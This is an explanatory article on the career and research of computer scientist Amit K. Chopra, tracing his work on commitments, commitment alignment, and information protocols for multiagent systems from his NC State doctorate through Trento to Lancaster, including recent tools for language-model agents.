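# Amit K. Chopra: Career and Research on Multiagent Systems, from NC State to Lancaster

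## Who is Amit K. Chopra, and how did he come to Lancaster?

Amit K. Chopra is a computer scientist at Lancaster University, in north-west England. He works on multiagent systems, in which independent programs, each acting for a person or organisation, interact by sending messages. The field is part of artificial intelligence but is closely related to software engineering and distributed computing (the study of programs that run on separate machines), and Chopra publishes in all three. Roughly, he studies how parties that do not control each other and cannot see inside each other's software can still do business through it and agree afterwards on who owed what to whom.

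His first listed paper dates from 2003. Much of his work since then concerns how to write promises precisely enough for a program to reason about them. He now calls the wider research programme interaction-oriented programming, and since 2018 he has also applied its ideas to the ethics of AI. His newest papers deal with language models. In *Ahoy* (Joshi, Singh and Chopra, 2026), agents built on these models choose a set of interaction rules and follow it to reach a user's goal, so programmers don't have to write a new agent for each set. *Strabo* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2026) applies the same line of research to the Universal Commerce Protocol, a Google-led effort to standardise how AI agents buy and sell online.

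### The basic terms, in one purchase

Suppose a woman orders a kettle from an online shop. She and the company behind the shop are the *principals*, the people or organisations with something at stake. The *agents* are the program on her phone that places the order and the program on the shop's servers that answers it. If the kettle never comes, the company, not its program, is accountable.

In *Interaction-Oriented Software Engineering* (2022), Chopra uses "autonomous" to mean that separate parties make their own decisions and nobody decides for all of them. In much of AI, the word describes a machine that operates without human help. By Chopra's definition, the shop would be autonomous even if its agent were a crude script, because the customer cannot make it sell. A *multiagent system* is the two agents together (or two thousand of them), exchanging messages with no central controller.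 Chopra contrasts this with the usual practice of software engineers, who design a system as though it were a single machine even when they mean to spread it over many computers.

The agents need rules for their messages. An *interaction protocol* specifies the messages that parties may exchange, and sometimes what those messages mean, but not how either party makes its decisions. Chopra, Christie and Singh (2025), in *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols*, work through a purchase with three messages: a request for an item, a payment and a shipment. The buyer must request the item before she can pay or the seller can ship. After that, the payment and shipment can come in either order or cross on the way. Sellers can therefore use the same protocol whether they ship at once because they trust their regular customers or wait for the money because they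 have a history of bad debts.

Those three messages do not yet establish what anyone owes. Suppose the shop's agent offers the kettle for £30. On Chopra's account, the offer creates a *commitment*, a conditional promise from a debtor to a creditor. Here the shop is the debtor and the customer is the creditor, and the shop promises to deliver the kettle if she pays £30. It owes her the kettle only once she pays, and delivering it discharges the commitment. If she accepts the offer, as Chopra and colleagues describe it, she also commits herself to paying the price.

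A commitment is one kind of *norm*, a standard of what one party may legitimately expect of another. Chopra's other examples are prohibitions, authorisations and powers. A prohibition might bar the shop from selling the customer's address, an authorisation might let the courier leave the parcel with a neighbour, and a power might let the marketplace remove the shop. Any of these norms can be broken. If the shop takes the £30 and sends nothing, a further norm may apply. In Chopra's version, the seller must refund 110% of the payment, and a repeat offender can lose its credentials to trade.

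Chopra does not want software to make the breach impossible, partly for the practical reason that no one in a decentralised system controls everybody's program. He also thinks that a party's freedom includes the freedom to break its word and take the consequences, and that people may later judge a particular breach to have done some good.

### Pune, Raleigh and Trento

Chopra earned a bachelor's degree in computer engineering from the University of Pune, in western India, in 1999. He then worked for two years as a software engineer at Persistent Systems, also in Pune, before moving to the United States in 2001 for graduate study at North Carolina State University in Raleigh. His *Curriculum Vitae*, from about 2025, lists a master's degree in 2003 and a doctorate in 2008, both in computer science.

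His supervisor for both degrees was Munindar P. Singh, who had taught at NC State since 1995 and remains his closest collaborator. Singh's *Curriculum Vitae* lists Chopra as a research assistant from August 2002 to May 2008, but Chopra gives a start date of January 2003 and leaves out 2006. Besides Singh, Chopra's main co-authors in these years were Nirmit Desai and Ashok Mallya, two of Singh's other doctoral students. Together they wrote about business processes that run across several companies and about using protocols to design them. A paper by Desai, Chopra and Singh on adapting such processes won the best student paper award at an IEEE conference on services computing in 2006.

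Chopra spent that year away from the university as a software intern at IBM's WebSphere Technology Institute in Research Triangle Park, near Raleigh. The job probably led to a US patent, issued in March 2011, that he shares with three other inventors. It covers a web-based service in which programs subscribe to messages that other programs publish.

Chopra returned to Raleigh in January 2007 and finished his doctorate the following year. His dissertation, *Commitment Alignment*, studies how to ensure that whenever a creditor concludes that a commitment holds, its debtor does too. The National Science Foundation and DARPA, the US military's research agency, helped fund the research, with further support from IBM and Intel.

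He was a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Trento, in northern Italy, from January 2009 to September 2012. From May 2010 to April 2012 he held a Marie Curie fellowship, a European Union grant for individual researchers, through a regional scheme called Trentino Cofund. The fellowship was worth €98,990 and supported research on modeling business services in terms of the parties' goals and their compliance with their agreements.

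At Trento, Chopra began writing papers with Paolo Giorgini, John Mylopoulos, Fabiano Dalpiaz and Elda Paja. Many of these papers are in requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that deals with what a system should do and for whom. Several from 2010 combine each party's goals with the commitments between parties. He also continued his earlier line of research. In an invited 2009 paper, *Programming Multiagent Systems Without Programming Agents*, Singh and Chopra proposed specifying how agents connect and treating the programming of any single agent as secondary.

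A third group of collaborators dates from about the same time. Matteo Baldoni and Cristina Baroglio, of the University of Turin, discussed agent interoperability with Chopra while he was writing his dissertation. They published their first paper with him in 2009 and more in 2011 and 2015. Baldoni also co-authored two conference papers with him in 2025.

Chopra lists his second Marie Curie fellowship as an Intra-European Fellowship of €200,371, running from July 2012 to June 2014, under the title "Requirements engineering for business protocols". The project description on CORDIS, the European Commission's register of research projects, uses the example of one bank settling a transaction with another. Neither bank can dictate what the other does, so they must rely on a protocol, and Chopra wanted a method for deriving such a protocol from the needs of the people involved. The register gives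 the coordinator's address as London SW7 2AZ, which is Imperial College's postcode. Yet Chopra lists no post at Imperial, and by October 2012, three months into the fellowship, he was working at Lancaster. It is unclear how much of the fellowship, if any, he spent in London.

### Lancaster

He joined Lancaster in October 2012 as a lecturer, the British equivalent of an assistant professor, and became a senior lecturer in August 2016. As of December 2026 he still holds that post, in the School of Computing and Communications, according to his Lancaster staff page.

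His largest grant began soon after the promotion. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, gave £1,550,248 to a project named Turtles, which Chopra dates from September 2016 to September 2023. His share was £686,507. The other £863,741 went to Nobuko Yoshida, a specialist in programming languages, whose part of the project began at Imperial College and later moved to Oxford. Lancaster University's *Dr Amit Chopra*, an older staff profile, lists his share as £677,000 and the start as September 2017, but Yoshida's part was under way by November 2016, so the earlier date looks right.

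Turtles aimed to bring commitments into distributed computing. In the project summary on the website of UKRI, the EPSRC's parent body, the applicants argued that most existing protocols specify the order of messages, which is too low-level for people and organisations that have made promises to each other. They also foresaw a new profession, the "protocol analyst". Chopra's and Yoshida's halves of the project seem to have proceeded largely separately. Yoshida's reported results concern session types, a way of checking that messages between programs follow an agreed pattern, and she is not a co-author of any paper in Chopra's publication list.

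At Lancaster, Chopra's most frequent co-author after Singh has been Samuel Christie, whose doctorate he co-supervised. Christie finished at NC State in 2022 and won its prize for the best computer science dissertation. He worked at both universities for a time, and Chopra, Christie and Singh's *Multiagent Foundations for Distributed Systems* lists him under both. Akın Günay and Thomas King wrote with Chopra between 2017 and 2019 on languages for protocols and commitments. Georgi Kanchev, who completed a doctorate under Chopra in 2019, instead looked for software requirements in users' online discussions. Chopra's CV names only Christie and Kanchev as doctoral students, and in August 2025 Lancaster University listed one current research student under his supervision. By comparison, his own supervisor had graduated thirty-four doctoral students by 2024.

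He has also done a good deal of unpaid editing, reviewing and conference organizing. He became an associate editor of *ACM Transactions on Internet Technology* in January 2013 and was a senior associate editor from July 2014 to December 2018. He also guest-edited journal issues on agent communication and on social computing. He has served on the programme committee of AAMAS, the main conference on multiagent systems, nearly every year since 2010, and was an area chair in 2019 and 2024. In 2016 he was programme chair of the conference Principles and Practice of Multiagent Systems. He is also a member of the EPSRC's peer review college, whose members assess grant applications.

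The smaller community closest to his work meets at the Engineering Multi-Agent Systems (EMAS) workshop, which was formed in 2012 when three older workshops merged. Chopra co-chaired EMAS in 2022 and joined its steering committee in 2024. Its *Organising Committee* page for 2026 lists him on both the steering and programme committees. *Ahoy* and *Strabo* both appeared at EMAS in May 2026.

He has also tried to reach people outside this circle. Between 2019 and 2021 he gave tutorials at three leading conferences on programming languages and distributed computing. In the slides for one, *Programming for Autonomy*, Chopra and Singh (2020) introduced norms to programming-language researchers using the example of a seller's commitment to deliver upon payment. From October 2018 to February 2019 he also worked with a start-up in Washington, DC, on financial contracts recorded on a blockchain, a shared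 ledger that no single party controls.

### How much of the work is joint

Singh co-authored 70 of the 90 items (78%) on the publication list that Lancaster University hosts. The count is a little rough because the list includes the dissertation and lists at least one piece of work twice, as a workshop paper and as the journal article that grew out of it. Singh co-authored everything from 2003 to 2008 except the dissertation, 13 of the 23 items from the Trento years (2009 to 2012), and 45 of the 54 from 2013 onwards.

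His time at Trento was the only period in which Chopra published nearly as much without his former supervisor as with him. Most of the languages and tools he has produced at Lancaster are joint work with Singh, and often with Christie too. Apart from the dissertation, he is sole author of five items on the list. One is the 2022 overview of the whole research programme, in which he writes "we" throughout.

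## What did his doctoral work on commitments show?

Chopra's graduate research began with a fault in how companies specified the dealings between their computer systems. They usually fixed the order of the messages. For example, a bookseller makes an offer, the customer accepts or rejects it, and if she accepts, the bookseller sends the book and then she pays. If she pays before the book arrives, she violates the specification even though the bookseller loses nothing, because compliance means only following the listed order. A designer could add this sequence to the specification, but only if she thought of it beforehand. In *Commitment Alignment as a Basis for Interoperability in Service Engagements*, Chopra and Singh use this case to argue that a specification should describe what messages mean in business terms.

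Chopra first addressed rigid protocols in his master's thesis, *Nonmonotonic Commitment Machines* (2003). The thesis uses a simplified version of NetBill, an existing protocol for online sales, which allowed only one sequence of steps from the customer's request to the merchant's receipt. A merchant could not advertise by sending an unrequested offer, and a customer short of money could not get someone else to pay. The thesis builds on Yolum and Singh's *Commitment Machines*, which describes a protocol by the commitments that its messages create and change. Under this approach, an agent violates the protocol only if it violates a commitment.

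Chopra added a way to handle exceptions. For example, a customer who has received goods must pay and cannot cancel, unless the goods are damaged. Such rules are awkward in classical logic, where new information never overturns an earlier conclusion, so he used a nonmonotonic logic, in which a default holds until some fact defeats it. He then gave the rules to the Causal Calculator, a program that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal, and asked how goods could be returned within three steps. In the program's solution, the customer accepts and so promises to pay on delivery, the merchant sends damaged goods, and the customer returns them and cancels the promise. The customer accepts before the merchant makes any offer, which the original NetBill would have forbidden.

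Chopra also proved that a program can translate these rules into an ordinary state machine, a fixed table of steps that runs faster. The machine allows nothing that the rules forbid, and it allows everything they permit if the exchange starts from the beginning. But the thesis assumes that every agent can see the commitments. His later dissertation examined what happens when each agent sees only its own messages.

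### The notation

Chopra writes a commitment as C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent). The antecedent is the condition, and the consequent is the promised result. His standing example has a bookseller called Bookie and a customer called Alice, and he gives their agents the same names:

C(Bookie, Alice, $12, BeatingtheOdds)

Bookie commits to Alice that if she pays $12, he will send her the book *Beating the Odds*. When she pays, she *detaches* the commitment, meaning its condition has come true and Bookie now owes her the book outright. Chopra writes the result as C(Bookie, Alice, ⊤, BeatingtheOdds), where ⊤ stands for "true". When Bookie sends the book, he *discharges* the commitment and it no longer holds. He can also discharge it by sending the book before she pays.

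The parties can change a commitment in five further ways, which Chopra took from earlier work by Singh:

| Operation | Who performs it | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Bookie | He makes the promise |
| Cancel | Bookie | He withdraws it |
| Release | Alice | She lets him off it |
| Delegate | Bookie | A third party, Charlie, makes Alice the same promise |
| Assign | Alice | Bookie makes Bob the same promise, and his promise to Alice still stands |

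With these operations, a protocol needs only a short list of what its messages mean. Offer and acceptance create the two parties' commitments, and a rejection releases Bookie. Payment and delivery messages report that the payment or delivery has happened. The list doesn't fix the order of messages, so Alice may pay first. She violates her commitment if she has promised to pay for the book, keeps it and doesn't pay.

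### How honest parties come to disagree

When two parties can send messages in any order, they may learn of the relevant events at different times. They may then disagree about which commitments hold, because a commitment, unlike a payment already made, can disappear. Chopra therefore needed a standard for when they still agree. They are *aligned* if the debtor recognises every commitment that the creditor does. The creditor need not recognise every commitment that the debtor does. If Bookie believes that he owes Alice a second book and she expects only one, they are still aligned, because nobody will be disappointed.

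In the dissertation, he finds that alignment can fail for three reasons. He calls the first autonomy. Agents may send messages whenever they like, so an offer and a rejection, or a payment and a cancellation, can cross on the way. The second is distribution, which means that one agent knows something another doesn't. For example, Alice promises to meet Bob at the lake if the sky is clear at 5 p.m. Bob sees a clear sky and expects her, but Alice can't see it from where she is and doesn't know that her promise has come due. The third is heterogeneity, which means that agents read the same message differently. For example, Alice takes Bookie's offer as a promise, while Bookie thinks he is bound only once she has sent an acceptance.

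Other researchers had proposed remedies for the first of these. One was to require an acknowledgement for every change, so that both sides see events in the same order. Chopra and Singh reject this because a debtor could then never cancel or even fulfil a promise without the creditor's agreement. They also reject giving every commitment a serial number. If Bookie promises one book for $12 and another for the same $12, then he should also have promised both for $12, but that combined promise has no number.

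### When a payment crosses a cancellation

In the hardest race, Bookie sends his offer, and both parties conclude that the commitment holds. Alice sends $12 and concludes that Bookie now owes her the book. Before the money reaches him, Bookie sends a cancellation. Alice disregards it when it arrives because she has already taken up the offer. When her $12 arrives, Bookie considers it late because he has already cancelled the offer. Every message has now been delivered, and the parties agree on what each one means, but Alice expects a book that Bookie does not think he owes.

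Chopra and Singh (2009), in *Multiagent Commitment Alignment*, see no fundamental reason to prefer either point of view. The protocol has to settle beforehand which event takes priority, and the losing side must then send one more message:

- If payment has priority, Bookie must respond to the late $12 by sending Create(Bookie, Alice, ⊤, BeatingtheOdds). He owes the book after all.
- If cancellation has priority, Alice must respond to the cancellation by sending Release(Bookie, Alice, ⊤, BeatingtheOdds). She gives up her claim.

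Neither of them has to wait for a reply. But the second rule leaves Alice $12 poorer with no claim to a book, so a sensible protocol would add a commitment to refund her. Alignment means that the parties agree about what they owe. It doesn't guarantee a fair result or prevent cheating. Where payment has priority, Alice could read the cancellation, pay anyway and still get her book. Chopra and Singh set this aside as a problem of trust, though Chopra suggests in his dissertation that a secure go-between could police it.

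### Five principles and a proof

This rule about conflicting actions is the principle of *priority*, one of five in the 2009 paper. Three of the others depend on one commitment being stronger than another, which means it promises at least as much and requires no more in return. Promising two books for $12 is stronger than promising one book for $12, which is stronger than promising one book in exchange for $12 and a coupon.

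*Novel creation* means that creating a commitment has no effect if the same or a stronger one has held before. Suppose Bookie gets no answer to his offer and repeats it while Alice's rejection is on its way. Without this principle, Alice sees the new offer last and thinks it stands, whereas Bookie sees the rejection last and thinks it doesn't. With the principle, the repeated offer has no effect, so both conclude there is no offer.

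*Complete erasure* means that cancelling or releasing a commitment also removes every weaker one. If Alice rejects two books for $12, she also rejects either book alone at that price. But cancelling or releasing a commitment has no effect if a strictly stronger one is in force.

*Accommodation* applies when a rejection arrives before the offer, much as a reply to a group email can arrive before the original. The agents treat the rejected commitment as though it had already held, so novel creation makes the late offer ineffective.

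Under *Notification*, a creditor who learns that a promise's condition has come true must tell the debtor, and a debtor who learns that the promised result has come about must tell the creditor. In the lake example, Bob therefore has to tell Alice that the sky is clear.

An awkward side effect of novel creation is that if Alice rejects an offer and Bookie later repeats it, the new offer has no effect, even though no messages crossed in transit. Chopra and Singh address this by putting identifiers on the payment and the book, so that the second offer concerns a different $12 and a different copy. Bookie can also improve the offer to two books for $12, which brings the single-book promise back into force as well.

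Chopra and Singh prove from these principles that any multiagent system whose agents follow the rules is aligned. They assume that each message has one sender and one recipient, that an agent knows only what it has sent or received, and that the network neither loses nor invents messages. They also assume that messages from one agent to another arrive in the order sent. They check agreement only when no message is in transit and every agent has sent the notices it owes.

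The proof starts before anyone has sent a message, when the parties trivially agree, and considers two ways agreement could later fail. First, Alice might gain a claim that Bookie doesn't know about. She can gain one only from a message Bookie sent or because a condition came true, in which case she must have notified him. Second, Bookie might drop a commitment that Alice still relies on. He can do so only if she released him, he cancelled, or the promised result came about, and he must have told her in the last two cases. Since no message is in transit, the other party has heard in every case.

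This proves that the agents will agree, but not that anything will get done. If Bob never looks at the sky, he and Alice will agree indefinitely that she has no duty to go to the lake. Chopra and Singh left progress to future work. Their evidence at this stage was the proof and modelled scenarios like the ones above, rather than trials of a working system.

### Agents that read a message differently

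The 2009 proof assumes that Alice and Bookie attach the same meaning to each message. *Constitutive Interoperability* (Chopra and Singh, 2008) had already dealt with pairs of agents that attach different meanings to messages. It uses the philosopher John Searle's idea that one act can count as another, just as raising a hand counts as a bid at an auction. Each agent has a list of rules for what its messages count as, such as "Offer means C(merchant, customer, pay, goods)". A procedure compares the two lists before the agents do any business.

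The procedure first checks that for every promise the customer thinks she is getting, the merchant has a rule that creates a promise at least as strong. A merchant who promises goods and a receipt satisfies a customer who expects only goods, but one who promises only a receipt does not. The procedure then checks that the merchant will recognise each way the customer might meet the promise's condition. If she pays in cash and he counts only credit cards as payment, she will conclude that the goods are due and he won't. It also checks that she will recognise each way he might fulfil his promise.

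The two lists do not have to match. Suppose a merchant sells only to adults and accepts a credit-card payment as proof of age, while his customer thinks she must pay by card and also supply her date of birth. They can trade safely, because by the time she believes she has met the conditions, he believes it too. If their beliefs were reversed, the check would fail, because she would pay by card and expect her goods while he was still waiting for her date of birth.

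Chopra and Singh sketch a proof that the procedure approves exactly those pairs of agents that would stay aligned. The procedure doesn't have to work through every possible exchange, but it handles only two agents and none of the operations for cancelling, releasing, delegating or assigning commitments. In his dissertation, Chopra combines the two results and concludes that no misalignment can occur. He limits the claim to the language in which agents state their meanings, and an agent cannot state in that language that a message cancels a commitment. The guarantee therefore would not cover two agents that disagreed about what counts as a cancellation.

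### The faults they found in 2015

In *Generalized Commitment Alignment* (2015), Chopra and Singh criticise their own method. In their most damaging example, a seller named Bookie offers Alice one book for $12 and, in an unrelated deal, another for $15. She pays for both just as he cancels the second offer, and the messages cross. Alice concludes that Bookie owes her each book, and she can logically combine the two promises into a single promise of both. That promise is stronger than the one he is trying to cancel, so under complete erasure his cancellation has no effect on her side.

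If cancellation has priority, Alice must release Bookie. Releasing him from the second book alone would do nothing, again because the combined promise is stronger. She has to give up the combined promise, and with it her claim to the first book, which nobody had tried to cancel. If Bookie owed her a million other items, she would have to give up those too. The identifiers they recommended in 2009 don't help, because the logic still combines the promises.

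They also objected that delivering messages in order requires a system to store any that arrive early, which is a burden in high-speed finance and on small devices with little memory. They argued that a busy system may always have a message in transit, so the 2009 guarantee might never apply to it. Finally, they thought the priority rules made the method needlessly complicated.

To fix this, they attach a transaction number to every condition, including the "true" in an unconditional commitment. Commitments with different numbers no longer combine. Cancel and release now each remove all of a transaction's commitments, and the transaction can never be used again. Once an agent knows that a payment, delivery or other event in a transaction has taken place, it may not add commitments to that transaction. Under these restrictions, messages can arrive in any order.

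If Alice pays while Bookie is cancelling, his cancellation ends her claim when it reaches her, and neither party has to send anything more. In effect, cancellation always takes priority, although Chopra and Singh present this as avoiding priority. A protocol can no longer favour the buyer who has already paid, and Bookie must use a new transaction if he wants to promise Alice a refund.

They also consider each commitment separately, without waiting until no messages are in transit. A state is *complete* for a commitment if the debtor recognises the commitment, or if the creditor either doesn't recognise it or knows that it has been fulfilled or removed. They prove that the complete states are exactly the aligned ones. This is nearly true by definition, since a creditor who knows that a commitment has been fulfilled or removed has stopped relying on it.

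The theorem on progress contributes more. It states that if agents send the required notices and every message eventually arrives, parties who disagree about a commitment will come to agree, unless a stronger one has replaced it. The result covers only the strongest commitments, and the proof is again a sketch. The theorem also doesn't address whether parties will keep their promises. Chopra and Singh had not yet built the method into a platform for programming agents, and they listed this first among their future tasks. Chopra's later language, Tosca, addresses part of the practical problem by generating protocols that preserve alignment.

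## How did he extend that work at Trento and Lancaster?

The alignment proofs show that two parties can agree on what they owe each other, but not that their promises are useful to them. At Trento, Chopra joined researchers who began with what people want from a system. Two of them, Paolo Giorgini and John Mylopoulos, had helped create Tropos, a method for designing multiagent systems from stakeholders' goals.

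Chopra's publication list at Lancaster University has two papers from 2010, both with Giorgini, Mylopoulos and Fabiano Dalpiaz, on reasoning about whether an agent's commitments are enough to meet its goals. In the kettle purchase, for example, the customer can't make a kettle, so she depends on the shop. The shop's promise to deliver one for £30 is enough if she has £30 and isn't in a hurry. If she needs the kettle by Friday, a promise with no delivery date isn't enough, even if the shop keeps it. She can work this out without knowing anything about the shop's goals or software.

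In November 2012, a month after Chopra moved to Lancaster, he and Singh set out their wider position in *Interaction-Oriented Software Engineering: Concepts and Principles*. Like their 2009 paper, it puts interactions before agents. Chopra dates this philosophy to the mid-1990s, well before he began research. The 2014 *Protos* paper brought Singh and the Trento group together to apply such ideas to sociotechnical systems, in which people and organisations, with the software that serves them, interact under shared norms. Chopra and his co-authors later cited it for the idea that a protocol captures the stakeholders' requirements, while each agent separately handles those of its own principal.

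### A protocol made of information

Even when commitments give messages their meaning, a protocol must rule out some exchanges, such as a refund before a payment. To specify these restrictions, Chopra has mostly used the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language (BSPL), which Singh introduced in 2011. For each message, a BSPL designer lists the information that the sender must already have and the information that the sender creates by sending it, instead of listing the order of messages. Chopra and Singh call the result an information protocol.

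Chopra, Baldoni and colleagues (2025), in *Azorus*, give a purchase protocol with six messages:

| Message | Sender and recipient | Needs | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | Seller to buyer | Nothing | ID, item, price |
| Accept | Buyer to seller | ID, item, price | Decision |
| Instruct | Buyer to bank | ID, price | Details |
| Transfer | Bank to seller | ID, price, details | Payment |
| Shipment | Seller to buyer | ID, item, price | Status |
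| Refund | Seller to bank | ID, item, payment | Amount, status |

The seller can make an offer at any time, and the offer sets the purchase's ID, item and price. When the offer arrives, the buyer knows all three and can accept the offer, instruct the bank to pay, or do both in either order. The bank can transfer the money only once it has the details in the buyer's instruction. The seller can ship as soon as it has made the offer, because it already knows everything a shipment needs. It can't send a refund until the transfer arrives, because before then it has no payment to refer to.

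Shipment and refund both produce the purchase's status. In BSPL, an agent can produce a piece of information only if it doesn't already have it. Once the seller has either shipped or sent a refund, it has the status and can't do the other, so the designer doesn't have to write a separate rule against doing both.

This works because the same agent sends both messages. If two agents could produce the same information, each might do so before hearing from the other. Baldoni, Christie and colleagues give an example in *Orpheus* (2025), using NetBill, the sales protocol from Chopra's master's thesis. They loosen the protocol so that the merchant can send goods before the customer accepts. A customer who has already paid could then send a rejection just as the merchant sends a receipt. Both messages produce an item called "done", so the purchase would have two conflicting values for it. A program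 that checks BSPL protocols catches the fault, and they fix it by removing "done" from the rejection.

Messages can arrive in any order. Chopra and his co-authors count 658 ways for the six-message purchase to run until nobody has anything left to send. In one of them, the seller receives the money and ships while the buyer's acceptance is still on its way.

### Finding the missing messages

An information protocol governs what agents may send, but they can still disagree about what they owe. In *Tosca* (2017), King, Günay and colleagues give the example of a customer who pays through an escrow service, a third party that holds the money. The merchant has promised that the goods will ship within five time units of payment if she pays within ten time units of his quote. She pays the escrow service and concludes that he must now have the goods shipped. But he hasn't heard about the payment,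 so he doesn't know that the five units have begun.

Tosca takes a protocol and a set of commitments and works out which extra messages the parties need. As under the 2009 notification principle, each party must be able to learn of the events that matter to it, such as a payment or a delivery. Tosca breaks each event down into individual messages. If the party that needs to know neither sends nor receives one of them, Tosca adds a message in which the original sender informs that party.

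In this case, Tosca adds one message, from the customer to the merchant, to report her payment. In a second commitment, the escrow service promises to pay the merchant once he has fulfilled his promise to the customer, so it needs to know about a quote and a shipment that it did not observe. Tosca generates four forwarding messages for this commitment, including one from the shipping company to the escrow service.

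Chopra and Singh's 2015 method placed requirements on how programmers built each agent. Tosca puts the notices into the protocol instead, and it also handles deadlines and commitments that depend on other commitments. King and colleagues sketch proofs that the additions don't introduce conflicting information or prevent an exchange from finishing, and that the parties can always reach agreement by sending more messages. But the disagreement remains if an agent chooses not to forward anything. The second proof assumes that network delays and inaccurate clocks won't lead the parties to different conclusions about a deadline. King and colleagues suggest making time limits about ten times longer than any such delay or error. They support the method with worked examples and proofs rather than tests of a running system.

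### The 2020 comparison

Chopra, Christie and Singh (2020) compared BSPL with four of the many other languages for writing protocols in *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems*. Scribble uses session types and is partly the work of Nobuko Yoshida, Chopra's partner on the Turtles grant. Trace-C and Trace-F use formulas that describe permitted sequences of events, and HAPN uses nested state machines.

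They judged how well each language lets parties act at the same time and lets designers extend a protocol. They also considered whether it can distinguish one purchase from another, keep the information in a purchase consistent, and support meanings such as commitments, and how much it assumes about the network. For each criterion, they wrote small, realistic cases as well as they could in all five languages and checked whether the results were valid under each language's own rules.

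Chopra and colleagues concluded that several of the languages fall short of what decentralised systems need, for example in what they assume about the network. HAPN assumes that the sender and recipient act in step, and Scribble assumes that messages between any two agents arrive in the order sent. BSPL assumes neither. They argue that agents should be able to follow a protocol correctly without such guarantees from the network. Chopra's own 2009 alignment proof would not meet this standard, since it relied on messages arriving in order.

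I would not read this as a neutral contest.

Singh invented BSPL and designed it to fit the same view of decentralised systems that the comparison's criteria come from. The comparison also, by design, gives little weight to tool support and popularity, which matter to anyone choosing a language. It is a good argument for BSPL where independent parties communicate over an unreliable network, but it is much less informative about a single company that controls its own network and can guarantee the order of messages.

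### Tools for programming agents

Even with a protocol, someone must still program the agents. The 2025 tool Orpheus works with Jason, an existing language in which an agent has beliefs, goals and plans. Jason programmers usually write a plan for each incoming message, which becomes awkward when an action depends on several messages. In an example from Baldoni and colleagues, a packer needs both a wrapped item and a shipping label, which can arrive in either order, so a programmer using ordinary Jason writes two plans, one for each order.

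Orpheus reads the protocol and generates an adapter, a layer of code that tracks which messages the agent can currently send. The programmer then needs only one plan, for reporting that the item is packed. Baldoni and colleagues evaluate Orpheus by comparing pieces of code like these, and give no measurements of speed or programmers' time. They also acknowledge that if a plan leaves out a piece of information that the message contains, the plan silently never runs.

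Azorus adds commitments to Orpheus, so that an agent can also act on what it owes or is owed. In the six-message purchase, the seller promises to ship within five seconds of payment if the payment arrives within five seconds of the offer. If the seller breaks this promise, it must refund the buyer within two seconds. Chopra and his co-authors built the tool and evaluated it conceptually.

Their example also shows how the two layers can conflict. A seller that misses the deadline owes a refund under its second promise. If it then ships anyway, the shipment produces the status, and the protocol no longer lets it send the refund. The method lets a designer write the commitments and the protocol separately, but she still has to check them against each other.

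In *Peach* (2026), Chopra, Christie and Singh try to spare programmers from dealing with the network at all. Peach uses Langshaw, a newer language by the same three researchers that describes actions instead of messages and ranks the parties' authority over each piece of information. In their example, a buyer tries to accept an item at a price of 100 while the seller quotes 90. Both may set the price, but the seller has higher authority, so the quote succeeds and the acceptance fails. The buyer then accepts at 90.

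The same agent code can run with three kinds of adapter. One collects actions in batches on a shared server, another has the server process each action immediately, and the third sends messages directly between agents. Chopra and colleagues have built prototypes of all three but report no test figures.

The choice of adapter can still affect the outcome. On the server that acts immediately, actions never compete, so the seller's higher authority has no effect. If the buyer's acceptance at 100 arrives first, it stands. Programmers may be able to switch adapters without changing their code, but their principals would want to know about the switch.

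### Language models as agents

An Ahoy user describes a goal in ordinary English and chooses the agent's roles. An adapter lists the messages that the agent can send at that moment, and a language model picks one and fills in the missing information. The adapter checks the result before sending it. Joshi and colleagues tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models:

| Test | What the agent did | Model calls | Time |
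|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a pen | Chose a $4 quote over a $5 one | 4 | 20 seconds |
| Preparing orders for shipping | Requested labels and wrapping | 11 | 64 seconds |
| Both roles at once | Bought three items and arranged their packing | 20 | 70 seconds |
| Choosing a delivery method | Chose express for an urgent order, standard for a cheap or unspecified one | 3 per order | 35 seconds per order |
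| New request during a purchase | Bought a trolley within its $29.99 budget as well as handling the pen | 6 | 14 seconds |

The adapter never had to reject a message, but the model chose only from messages that the protocol already allowed. The tests are better evidence that the model could fill in messages correctly and make sensible choices in simple cases. None of them involved another agent trying to cheat. Joshi and colleagues left comparisons with other methods to future work, so it is unclear how much the formal protocol helped, or whether the same model could have made these purchases with instructions in plain English.

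They also ask when such an agent should consult its user. Drawing on Chopra's older work, they suggest that the agent should ask before making a new commitment, but not before carrying out one that the user has already approved. It could then pay for a pen that the user had agreed to buy, but would have to ask before agreeing to buy another.

Strabo tests the approach against software from outside the group. Christie and colleagues rewrote the checkout part of the Universal Commerce Protocol in Langshaw and found assumptions that the original leaves unstated. One is that a shopping agent waits for a reply before sending its next request. If the agent changes an order and immediately confirms it, the confirmation could arrive first and the shop could process the old order.

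They then connected a Peach agent to Google's sample merchant server, and it completed checkouts. They don't say how many, and they describe the test as a demonstration of feasibility. The shopping agent was an ordinary program with sample data, not a language model. It took 97 lines of code, compared with 915 for Google's sample client. A fairer count includes the 163-line program that translates between Peach and Google's server, for a total of 260 lines, still less than a third of Google's.

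The rewritten checkout also has drawbacks. Langshaw doesn't let an agent change information it has already supplied, so a customer who wants to revise an order must cancel it and start again. An observer can't tell such a revision from a real cancellation. The test also ran through a shared server, so it didn't cover the decentralised operation that Chopra has argued for through most of his career.

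Some researchers elsewhere have begun using information protocols, although the clearest examples involve his collaborators. Baldoni, Baroglio and four others connected BSPL to SARL, another agent programming language, in a 2025 paper without Chopra. *Discovery and Enactment of Declarative Interaction Protocols in Dynamically Open Settings* (2026), which Chopra co-wrote with Ciortea, Schultz and a fourth researcher, describes agents that entered an online marketplace from a single web address, found the protocols and trading partners there, and completed a sale. Google's server took part in the Strabo test unchanged, which shows that the tools can work with commercial software, but not that Google or any other company has adopted them.

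## Why does he look for ethics in social systems rather than in single machines?

Chopra's commitments and protocols set out what parties may expect of each other, but each party remains free to violate those expectations. In 2018 he and Singh applied this approach to the ethics of AI. Researchers in that field often asked how a single machine should choose between bad options. They commonly used the trolley problem, in which a person must either let five people die or kill one to save them, and had adapted it to self-driving cars.

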